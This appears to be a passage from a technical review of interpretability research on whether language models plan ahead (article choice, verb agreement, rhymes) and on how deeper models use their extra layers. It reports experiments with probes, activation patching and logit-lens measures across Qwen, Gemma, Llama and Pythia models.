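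When the middle-sized models fail, fewer planning features are active, which suggests that they fail at least partly because they don't retrieve the noun early enough. If so, the 14-billion-parameter model would succeed mainly because it has more dependable features at the start of a chain that smaller models also have. That fits the idea of stronger features better than the idea of longer chains. The evidence is indirect, because the successes and failures involve different nouns, and easier nouns could produce both more active features and more correct articles.

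### The right number after the wrong verb

A second task separates knowing an answer from preparing for it. The prompt describes some animals, says how many left, and has the model complete a sentence such as "Now there is 1 dog". The verb depends on the result of the subtraction, although it comes first. All the models were nearly perfect when the answer called for "are". When it called for "is", the two smallest failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and those with 8 billion or more were perfect. (The main text of the paper places the failures below 14 billion parameters, but the detailed results put the 8-billion-parameter model among the successes.)

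The small models could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number almost every time, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did much worse, because after "is" they tended to write 1 even when the correct answer was larger. They seem to have learned a stronger link between verb and number, so that the number affects which verb they predict and the verb affects which number they predict. Measuring only the number after a wrong verb would therefore misleadingly suggest that the larger models are worse at arithmetic.

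A small model that writes the wrong verb and then the right number may have done the subtraction only after choosing the verb. The interventions are better evidence of when the model had the number. Features for the number 1 were sometimes active before the verb, even in models that did poorly, and changing them affected the choice of "is".

The improvement on this task does not require more layers, since recall of "is" rose from just below chance in Qwen3-4B to perfect in Qwen3-8B, and both have 36. Training also matters, because base and instruction-tuned models with the same architecture and number of parameters performed differently. The base models were slightly better at "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards but much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen point out that the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task needs arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

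Tests of agreement in other languages gave mixed results. In Spanish, where the planned noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6. The models had few active planning features, and changing them had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". On ten such sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features in one sentence with those from another. The model then used the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size. Ten sentences are too few to establish a trend, but the effect is in the expected direction.

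### Rhymes in Qwen-3

Choosing an article or a verb requires planning only a token or so ahead. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. Rhyming accuracy rose to about 60% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Including rhymes that match only in the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", raised that figure to about 80%.

The circuits show that the larger models usually begin the second line with little sign of planning and work out the rhyme near its end. There, features for the approaching end of a line become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where features for its sound are active. The heads bring that information forward, and the model writes a word that rhymes. On couplets that the models had originally rhymed, suppressing the features for the approaching end of a line cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% in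 all but the smallest model.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those of a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that they rhyme only about 60% of the time without interference. So these models plan forward in the sense defined above. The words in the middle of the line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

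However, the changed words did not help the model reach the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without the intervention, then had the model supply it while they kept pushing towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned backward, the new rhyme should have been more likely after the lines written under the intervention, but it was about equally likely after both kinds of line. A comparison without the push overstates the evidence for backward planning. The original rhyme returned nearly 100% of the time after the original lines and about 60% of the time after the changed ones, but the first figure is inflated because the study included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

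In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report backward planning in all 23 models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters and include Qwen3. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added 1.5 times the average difference between the two rhymes' activations to a single token at the end of the first line. This changed one Gemma model's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often with steering as without it.

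The two findings may be compatible because the tests differ. A phrase such as "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light", so a model could pass Maar and colleagues' test by choosing its rhyme a few words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans in a minority of couplets, where a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night".

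The researchers boosted features of this kind while the models continued unrelated children's stories. In one story, a girl saw a cat and followed it. With the boost, she saw a cat "in the night". Larger models adapted the words before the target word more often. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and led up to the word properly. The researchers judged by hand, on a sample, whether outputs led up to the word properly, and they say they are rather uncertain about the mechanism.

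They suggest that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with those where planning reduces the training loss most. A model would learn to plan for a common choice, such as "a" or "an", before a rare case, such as the middle of a couplet, and a small model may not have room for both. This resembles the quantization hypothesis that Gurnee and colleagues used to explain which features are already present in small models.

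Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found a similar mixture within one small model, Gemma-2-2B. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The same model did plan on some programming tasks. When sorting a list by the second item of each entry, it wrote a comma after the list's name because it would need the index 1 several tokens later. Suppressing the features for "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Since a model with 2 billion parameters can plan on one task and improvise on another, planning does not begin at a single model size.

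### Reading a rhyme at the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the planned rhyme at the line break, after the last word of the first line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined whether 14 open models also store the rhyme there and whether they use the information at that position. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

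Each model wrote the second lines of 1,200 couplets. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the final word from the hidden state at a particular token and layer, then tested them on the other 200. They compared the probe at the line break with the one at the first token of the second line. If rhyme information merely built up as a model processed more text, the probe at the later token should do at least as well. A more accurate probe at the line break would suggest that the information is concentrated there.

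This advantage grew with model size. At the layer where it was largest, the advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe eight tokens ahead of its target did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Eight tokens is also the average distance from the line break to the rhyming word, so the couplet probes aren't just detecting something that any hidden state contains.

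With 200 test items, an accuracy near one half has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the difference between two such accuracies could be off by about ten. Gemma's rise of 27 points is well beyond that, but its starting value of 0.11 is barely distinguishable from zero. Choosing the layer with the largest gap also favours deeper models.

Another problem is that every model wrote its own rhymes. A small model that often fails to rhyme ends its lines with words that are harder to predict from the first line, even if it represents the sound of "fright" perfectly. The gap may therefore grow partly because larger models rhyme more consistently. Training a probe to detect the sound of the first line's last word would avoid this problem, because that word is the same for every model.

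### What happens when the information is replaced

Ma and Rui then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word. For example, one line ends "a sudden sense of fright" and the other "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the "fright" line, replaced the hidden state at one token with the state from the "fear" line, and let the model continue. In a successful case, it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" although the prompt still says "fright".

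This table shows the percentage of completions that used the new rhyme when the researchers replaced one token's hidden state in every layer.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
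| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma model responds strongly at the line break. The low line-break figures for the other models are informative because replacing the last word does change the rhyme in most of them, so the method works there. (The smallest Qwen3 model hardly responds at either token, probably because it seldom rhymes at all, so its result says little about where a plan would be.)

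Replacing one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, shows the rhyme information moving from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, replacing the last word changes the rhyme and replacing the line break does not. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word drops sharply, while the effect at the line break rises to a peak of 0.63 at layer 33. By then, the later layers use the information mainly from the line break.

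Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such change. Probes can read the rhyme at the line break in both models, but replacing the hidden state there has almost no effect at any layer, while replacing it at the first line's last word changes the rhyme throughout the layers. For Qwen3, this agrees with the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen found, where attention heads fetch the sound from the end of the first line when the second is nearly finished. The line break may contain the rhyme only because it attends to the word before it. Probe accuracy at a token can therefore increase with model size even if the model doesn't use the information there.

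A model may still make some use of the line break even if patching it has a weak effect. The patch leaves the last word in place, and that word still points to the old rhyme, so the patch tests whether the line break can override it. A model that drew a little on both, but more on the last word, could produce the same result. One could test for a smaller contribution by blocking attention to the last word and then replacing the line break.

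The numbers for Gemma-3-27B are also less precise than they look. The peak of 0.63 comes from five pairs of lines with 20 completions each. Completions of the same pair resemble one another, so the 100 results contain much less information than 100 separate pairs would. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Resampling whole pairs gave a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78, but that interval is itself rough because it is based on only five pairs.

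The difference between models is better established than the exact rate. Ma and Rui repeated the test on the three largest models with steering vectors calculated from 1,000 prompts. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and had no clear effect in the other two. Replacing the hidden state at the last word with zeros, or with the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect of patching depends on the rhyme information it introduces.

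### Tracing the effect to five attention heads

Some part of Gemma-3-27B has to carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui first replaced the outputs of attention heads in layers 27 to 45 at the line break, one head at a time, and found that no single replacement had an effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attends to the last word. The top three heads, two in layer 28 and one in layer 30, put between 95% and 99% of their attention at the line break on that word.

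Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect. Replacing the top five made 46% of completions use the new rhyme, about three quarters of the 63% achieved by replacing the entire hidden state at the best layer. The fourth and fifth heads attend to the last word much less exclusively than the first three, but adding them produced most of the effect. Strong attention to a word therefore helps identify which heads carry information, but it is a poor measure of how much each contributes.

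A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the hidden state at the last word replaced, and stored the output of each of the five heads at the line break. Then they ran the unchanged prompt and inserted only those stored outputs. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, achieving 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect, nor did replacing MLP outputs at the line break.

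The set of five heads probably isn't exact. Of the sizes the researchers tried, five gave the highest rate, but sets of up to nine gave 44% or more. With 15 heads the rate fell to 32%, perhaps because the additional heads carried conflicting information. The 90% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of lines, and its interval extends beyond 100%. The researchers also note that other rhymes might involve other heads. The main finding, that a few heads in two layers carry most of the information, is less sensitive to these problems because the researchers ranked the heads by attention rather than by their effect on the rhyme.

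### Differences that size does not explain

Model size alone does not seem to determine whether a model uses the line break. Llama-3.1-70B does not use it, although it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, which does. Among the 23 models Maar and colleagues tested, steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B is smaller than Gemma-3-12B, where the line break had no effect in either study.

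Tokenization differences between the families cannot fully explain this. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following line break as a single token, while Gemma-3 separates them. The smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them, yet don't use the line break. Something else about the architecture or training must matter, and neither study identifies it.

In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced the later half of the information's route, from the end of the first line to the words of the second. In four examples, replacing the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line as well as to the line break, so some of the information can bypass the line break even in a model that uses it.

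An experiment by Maar and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B supports this. They prevented all later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and prepared its lines for the rhyme, though somewhat less well than with both available. The second route therefore gives the model at most a modest advantage on these couplets. It is also unclear whether this route explains why the two Gemma models that have it plan comparatively well.

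The same researchers tried to steer two models between "light" and "night", which rhyme, so the sound alone doesn't determine the word. Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Larger models may therefore represent a particular word in advance where smaller ones represent only its sound, but this comparison covers only one pair of words and two models from different generations.

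## Whether deeper models compute more or spread the same work over more layers

In the planning experiments, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B performed very differently on verb agreement although both have 36 layers, so some improvements do not come from added depth. To find out what extra layers contribute, researchers have removed layers, skipped them for part of a text, and compared the layers of shallow and deep models. Most results suggest that a deeper model does much the same work in smaller steps. It is less clear whether a few tokens, such as the answer to a multi-step question, still receive a longer computation.

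### Models with missing layers

The first evidence came from removing layers after training. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Lad and colleagues skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and found that models were robust to both changes except near the beginning and end of the network.

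Removing early layers harms a model much more than removing late ones. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed two adjacent layers at a time from the 32-layer model Pythia-6.9B and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Perplexity was 19.3 for the intact model, 32.4 without two of its late layers, and 178.5 without two near the beginning.

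The layer-removal studies agree that mathematical tasks, such as the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, are an exception, suffering more than others. This fits the idea that multi-step problems need many layers, each building on earlier results. But answer length could also explain it. A written GSM8K solution usually runs to many tokens, and one wrong token can spoil it, while an MMLU answer is a single letter. If missing layers caused an error at 1% of tokens, a 100-token solution would be correct only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), even if the model never chained any steps internally.

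### The size and direction of each layer's contribution

Because mathematics had proved so sensitive, Csordás and colleagues used math problems to look for signs that layers build on one another. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten random GSM8K problems. They repeated many of these experiments on Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and on Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion.

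They first compared the length of what each layer adds with the length of the hidden state it receives:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

The ratio was fairly steady over the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

Part of the decline follows from the architecture. The hidden state gets longer as layers add to it, so a contribution of constant length becomes a smaller share of the total. If each layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far, the ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{l}$, or 0.22 at layer 20 and 0.13 at layer 60. This decline is gradual, so the sharp drop needs another explanation.

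The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the hidden state. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value means it removes some of it, and zero means it adds something in a new direction. After a few early layers, the values in the first half of the model were mostly negative. Near the middle, they switched abruptly to positive. These interpretations are rough, because a layer can both remove one feature and add another, and superposition makes new features overlap with old ones.

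A layer's contribution can be small and still matter. Xu's experiments showed that small changes to the final hidden state can alter a prediction considerably if they are in the right directions. One has to remove a layer and see what changes to find out what it does.

### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice. In the second run they skipped one layer, $s$, by passing its input straight to the next. They then compared what every later layer $l$ added in the two runs:

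$$C(s,l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l \rVert}$$

The bars mark the second run. A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original contribution. The researchers took the highest value over all tokens and prompts, so a dependence at even one token would show up.

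Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed what later layers added much less, but it affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore matter for the current prediction, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

In a second version, the researchers picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. So these layers don't seem to compute intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

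Some of this decline is unavoidable. A layer's output at one token can affect the hidden states of later tokens only through attention in later layers. In an 80-layer model, the output of layer 79 can reach later tokens only through layer 80, and the output of layer 80 can affect them only through the word the model generates. But the output of layer 45 can still reach later tokens through 35 more layers, so this limit doesn't explain a drop near the middle.

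The pattern is weaker in the Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B departs from it. Its early layers barely build on what earlier tokens computed. Information starts to move between tokens at around layer 40, mostly in a single layer. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models behave more like Llama and don't show this late transfer at a similar relative depth, which suggests that the 32B model isn't simply a stretched version of them.

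### Reading the prediction early

If the second half only refines a prediction, a rough version should be readable at the halfway point. The logit lens tests this by applying the model's unembedding to an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one. Csordás and colleagues compared the resulting probabilities $q$ with the final ones $p$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

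which is zero when the two are identical. They also counted how many of the five most likely tokens the two had in common. From about the middle of the network, the divergence fell and the overlap rose sharply. The change began at around the same layer where contributions shrank and layers stopped affecting later tokens.

The agreement between these tests is good evidence that something changes near the middle, but weaker evidence that the remaining layers only make small adjustments. The lens can detect a prediction only in the form that the unembedding uses, so an answer may be present earlier in another form. Predictions could also converge on average even if a late layer replaces a wrong answer with the right one for some tokens.

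### Whether harder questions use later layers

A model that solves a problem step by step inside one forward pass should use deeper layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues summarised how deep the important layers are in a depth score:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured by how much skipping the layer affects future tokens. If only layers 10, 20 and 30 mattered, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the score would be $5 + 6 + 6 = 17$. The researchers calculated the score for questions from MQuAKE, grouped by number of hops, and from MATH, a set of competition-style problems grouped by difficulty. They used 20 random questions for each level. The score did not rise with the number of hops or with difficulty in any of the Llama and Qwen models.

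The score is not very sensitive to small shifts. If a harder question moved 2% of the total importance from layer 20 to layer 40 and changed nothing else, the score would rise by only 0.4 layers, which could easily go undetected with 20 questions. The score also doesn't account for whether the model answers correctly, and a model that never attempts the last hop wouldn't need more depth.

In a second test, on individual prompts, the researchers replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state that carries no specific information, then measured the effect on the answer. If a model works through an arithmetic expression in order, the numbers it needs last should matter until a later layer than the numbers it needs first. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers stopped mattering together, at about the middle layer. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, though the second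 half of the layers again had little effect. Qwen models used more of their layers, but they did not use more layers for later steps than for earlier ones.

### Matching the layers of two models

None of these tests compares a shallow model with a deep one. For that, Csordás and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one, $28 \times 48 = 1{,}344$ maps in all, and measured the relative error:

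$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert}$$

where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one. Two simple accounts of the extra 20 layers predict different matches.

| Layer in the 1.5B model | Relative depth | Best match if the work is stretched | Best match if new work comes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 12 | 7 |
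| 14 | 50% | 24 | 14 |
| 21 | 75% | 36 | 21 |
| 28 | 100% | 48 | 28 |

The researchers found a clear pattern in which layers at the same relative depth in the small and large models predicted each other best. If the large model used its extra layers for new computation, layers 29 to 48 would hold results that the small model never computes, and no map from the small model should predict them well. The researchers concluded that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

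The diagonal rules out the possibility that the large model completes the small model's computation at layer 28 and then does something else. But the first and last layers of the two models should match even if the large model adds new steps, because both models start from tokens and end by predicting the next token. New steps would more plausibly be in the middle, where they would appear as a band of layers with high error. Some ranges of layers were in fact harder to predict than others.

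A small new computation could also leave the diagonal intact. Suppose the best map misses a quarter of a layer's squared length, a relative error of 0.5. If the large model also computes an intermediate answer that accounts for another 1% of the squared length, and the small model has no trace of it, the error rises only to $\sqrt{0.26} \approx 0.51$. A result that the model computes on one token in a thousand would be even harder to see in an average. The test therefore shows what most of the added layers do on most tokens, and only for one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

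### Signs in the same study that depth matters

Deeper models perform better. Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression to 132 base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, with depth, width and MLP layer size as predictors. Depth was highly significant ($p < 0.0001$), even when they grouped models by family. The regression doesn't include the amount of training data, so deeper models may also have been better trained. Even if depth is the cause, the benefit could come from spreading the same work over more layers in smaller steps, making each prediction more accurate.

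Models trained only on mathematics gave stronger evidence of sequential computation. The researchers trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems. Some were standard transformers, and others used MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, so the model can use what a layer has learned both early and late in the forward pass. In the Pushkin example, such a model could find the number 37 and then reuse an earlier layer to look up the order of the states.

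All these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, MoEUT most clearly. The standard model left the second half of its layers largely unused, as the big language models do, when it was trained to predict the question as well as the answer. It used many more layers when trained to predict only the answer. The researchers suggest that predicting the random numbers in a question takes up capacity that the model could otherwise use for calculation.

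Using more depth did not guarantee better answers. On problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% when trained on answers alone but 36% when trained on questions too. The standard transformer scored 48% and 41%, respectively. The evidence about depth use comes from inspecting four problems by hand, and several of the models got one of them wrong.

Further training of an existing language model had a much smaller effect. After 10,000 steps on the same kind of arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use its later layers more, but only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

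### Larger models, reasoning training and harder tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated effective depth from three of the earlier curves. The first estimate is the layer where contributions switch from removing features to strengthening them. The other two come from the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

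They tested each model on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school mathematics contest). The ranges below cover all three tasks for the base models. The two smallest base models are specialised in mathematics.

| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | KL divergence halved | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 20–23 | 23 |
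| 7B | 28 | 11–16 | 23 | 24 |
| 14B | 48 | 27–30 | 40–42 | 45 |
| 32B | 64 | 43–46 | 57–60 | 59–61 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays at a roughly constant share of total depth. By the first measure, the switch comes about 60% of the way through the smallest model and 70% through the largest. The researchers note that the logit-lens measures rise somewhat more with size.

Although the share of layers before the switch stays constant, their number grows from about 17 to more than 40. The measures can't show whether those layers carry out more dependent steps or divide the same steps more finely, because they locate a change in what layers do and don't count how many layers build on earlier results.

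The comparison with reasoning models is more informative because it holds the architecture fixed. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models are Qwen models with further training on long chains of thought. They are much better at difficult problems, but their effective depth was no greater. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the switch came at layers 26, 30 and 30 on the three tasks, compared with 27, 30 and 30 before the extra training. The better reasoning therefore seems to come from writing more steps, each of which starts again at the first layer, rather than from more computation within one pass. One smaller R1-Distill model had an effective depth of layer 1 on GSM8K by the KL measure, compared with layer 22 for its base model. This extreme value reflects the measure more than the model, and the researchers acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable.

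Task difficulty made little difference either. The base 14-billion-parameter model switched three layers later on the mathematical tasks than on HellaSwag, but by the overlap measure it switched at layer 45 on all three tasks.

### Following a chain to a one-word answer

Averaging may explain why these studies found no effect of difficulty. Most tokens in a solution to a contest problem are easy to predict, so a few that need a long computation would hardly affect the mean. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by using questions with one-token answers. Their stories chain together 2 to 10 family relations. In one, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, and Juan is Jim's brother, so Juan is Kenneth's grandson. They wrote 100 stories for each length and tested five model families with up to 14 billion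 parameters.

In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the answer beginning to emerge at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Extra layers can't fully explain this difference, because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have 28 layers. An easier question may also produce a stronger signal, which would become visible at an earlier layer even if the same layers computed it.

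The researchers then used activation patching to follow one relation through the network. They changed a word such as "brother" to "father" and copied hidden states from the original story into the altered one. Copying the changed word's state restored the original answer only at layers before the information had moved to other tokens. In longer stories, it moved at earlier layers, leaving more layers to combine it with the other relations. A second sign of adaptation, earlier arrival at the final token, disappeared when the stories used a wider variety of relations.

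Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories. When they retrained all the parameters, the pattern became clearer, with answers to longer chains emerging later in the network, but the models could no longer model ordinary text and did poorly on chains longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention layers, using a small number of added parameters, the models kept their general abilities and handled chains of 11 to 15 relations. However, the answer in these models emerged at about the same layer for every chain length, even though they spread the mixing of information over more layers for long chains.

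This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, where a model used more depth once it no longer had to predict the questions. In both cases, predicting ordinary text seems to occupy layers that the model could otherwise use for a longer chain of steps. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) reports that different models distribute computation in similar ways on similar inputs, which suggests that the input partly determines how much of the network a prediction needs. However, the amount of computation a model uses is separate from the number of dependent steps it takes.

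### Why smaller steps still reduce the loss

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) examined why added layers help if they only repeat similar work. They measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers each turned the state by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. The rest were mostly the first tokens of documents, whose states hardly changed in those layers. Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so each middle layer turned the state about half as far in a model with twice as many layers.

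To see what this does for performance, they fitted the loss of about 200 Chinchilla models with separate terms for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and training data $D$:

$$L = L_0 + A\,\ell^{-a} + B\,m^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}$$

The exponent for depth, $a$, was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. The exponent for width, $b$, was 0.98 ± 0.08, which supports the earlier estimate near 1 even with depth taken into account.

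Averaging would explain an exponent of 1. Suppose that each of $\ell$ layers makes its own attempt at the same transformation and contributes a share $1/\ell$ of the result, with an independent error of typical size $\epsilon/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\ell} \times \frac{\epsilon}{\ell} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, which gives $\epsilon^2/\ell$, an exponent of 1. If the layers followed a smooth path in ever finer steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 3 once training has converged. Liu and colleagues confirmed both values in small networks trained to imitate a deeper one. The language models' exponent is much closer to 1. Their successive layers also move the hidden state in nearly unrelated directions, which is further evidence against a smooth path.

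On this account, each added layer makes one more noisy estimate of a similar update, so "smaller steps" may be a slightly misleading description. The researchers allow for some composition, because layers could form a few groups with different functions and average only within each group. When they traced how Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", one group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group extracted the city. A larger model could then have more layers per group, more groups, or both. The averages over ordinary text favour more layers per group, but a group that is active only on rare inputs would not change those averages much.

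### Computations that take several layers together

Kim and Lim question whether similar layers are really redundant. They measure how far one layer's output depends on another's. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a state $h$, the joint part of two successive layers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\bigl(h + g_i(h)\bigr) - g_j(h)$$

The effect of layer $i$ on layer $j$ is what layer $j$ adds after layer $i$ has run, minus what layer $j$ would have added if layer $i$ had not run. For three or more layers, subtracting everything that smaller subsets can explain leaves the part that needs the whole set. The length of the result is divided by the length of the last layer's actual contribution.

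They applied this to adjacent layers in seven models, at several points in training. The joint part grew during training in every model and for every group size from two to six. These are the Pythia results:

| Pythia model | Layers | Two layers, before → after training | Six layers, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
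| 1.4B | 24 | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |

The joint part also affects the output. Removing the three-layer part from Pythia-6.9B multiplied its perplexity by 809, while removing a random vector of the same length doubled it. Removing the joint part did more damage in all 35 comparisons, though by narrow margins in Amber-7B.

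These results rule out a model whose layers all work independently, but they don't show that larger models compute longer chains. In the table, neighbouring layers depend on each other slightly less in the deeper models, as one would expect if each layer did less, but the models were in the same order before training. The six-layer values show no trend with size. A layer that corrects the previous layer's error also depends on that layer, so even layers that refine a single result would have a joint part. The measure also covers only adjacent layers, and Csordás and colleagues found that distant layers can interact strongly.

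### Whether the architecture limits the use of depth

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated depth from width by training models of about 400 million parameters in shapes from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. It compared the standard residual stream with nine variants. In one, Full AttnRes, each layer reads a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Another, hyper-connections (HC), keeps several parallel streams and learns how to mix them.

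The last column of the table gives the share of layer pairs with a layer-skipping score $C(s,l)$ above 0.45, counting only pairs in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models.

| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strongly dependent late pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% |

Making a standard model of this size deeper and narrower made its predictions slightly worse. The same change improved predictions in the other two designs, which kept improving up to 70 layers, and made their late layers depend more on one another. The standard residual stream therefore seems to be part of why late layers do so little. At 1.6 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found the same benefit for Full AttnRes but less clear results for HC.

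A standard model may still gain some useful layers when its parameter count grows along with its depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) fitted a linear approximation to each layer and counted the layers whose nonlinear computation made a significant difference to performance. All layers of a 12-layer model met this criterion, compared with 18 layers of a 32-layer model with 2.56 times as many parameters. With 20 more layers, the larger model had six more effective layers, so it did more than spread the same work over more layers but did not fully use the extra depth.

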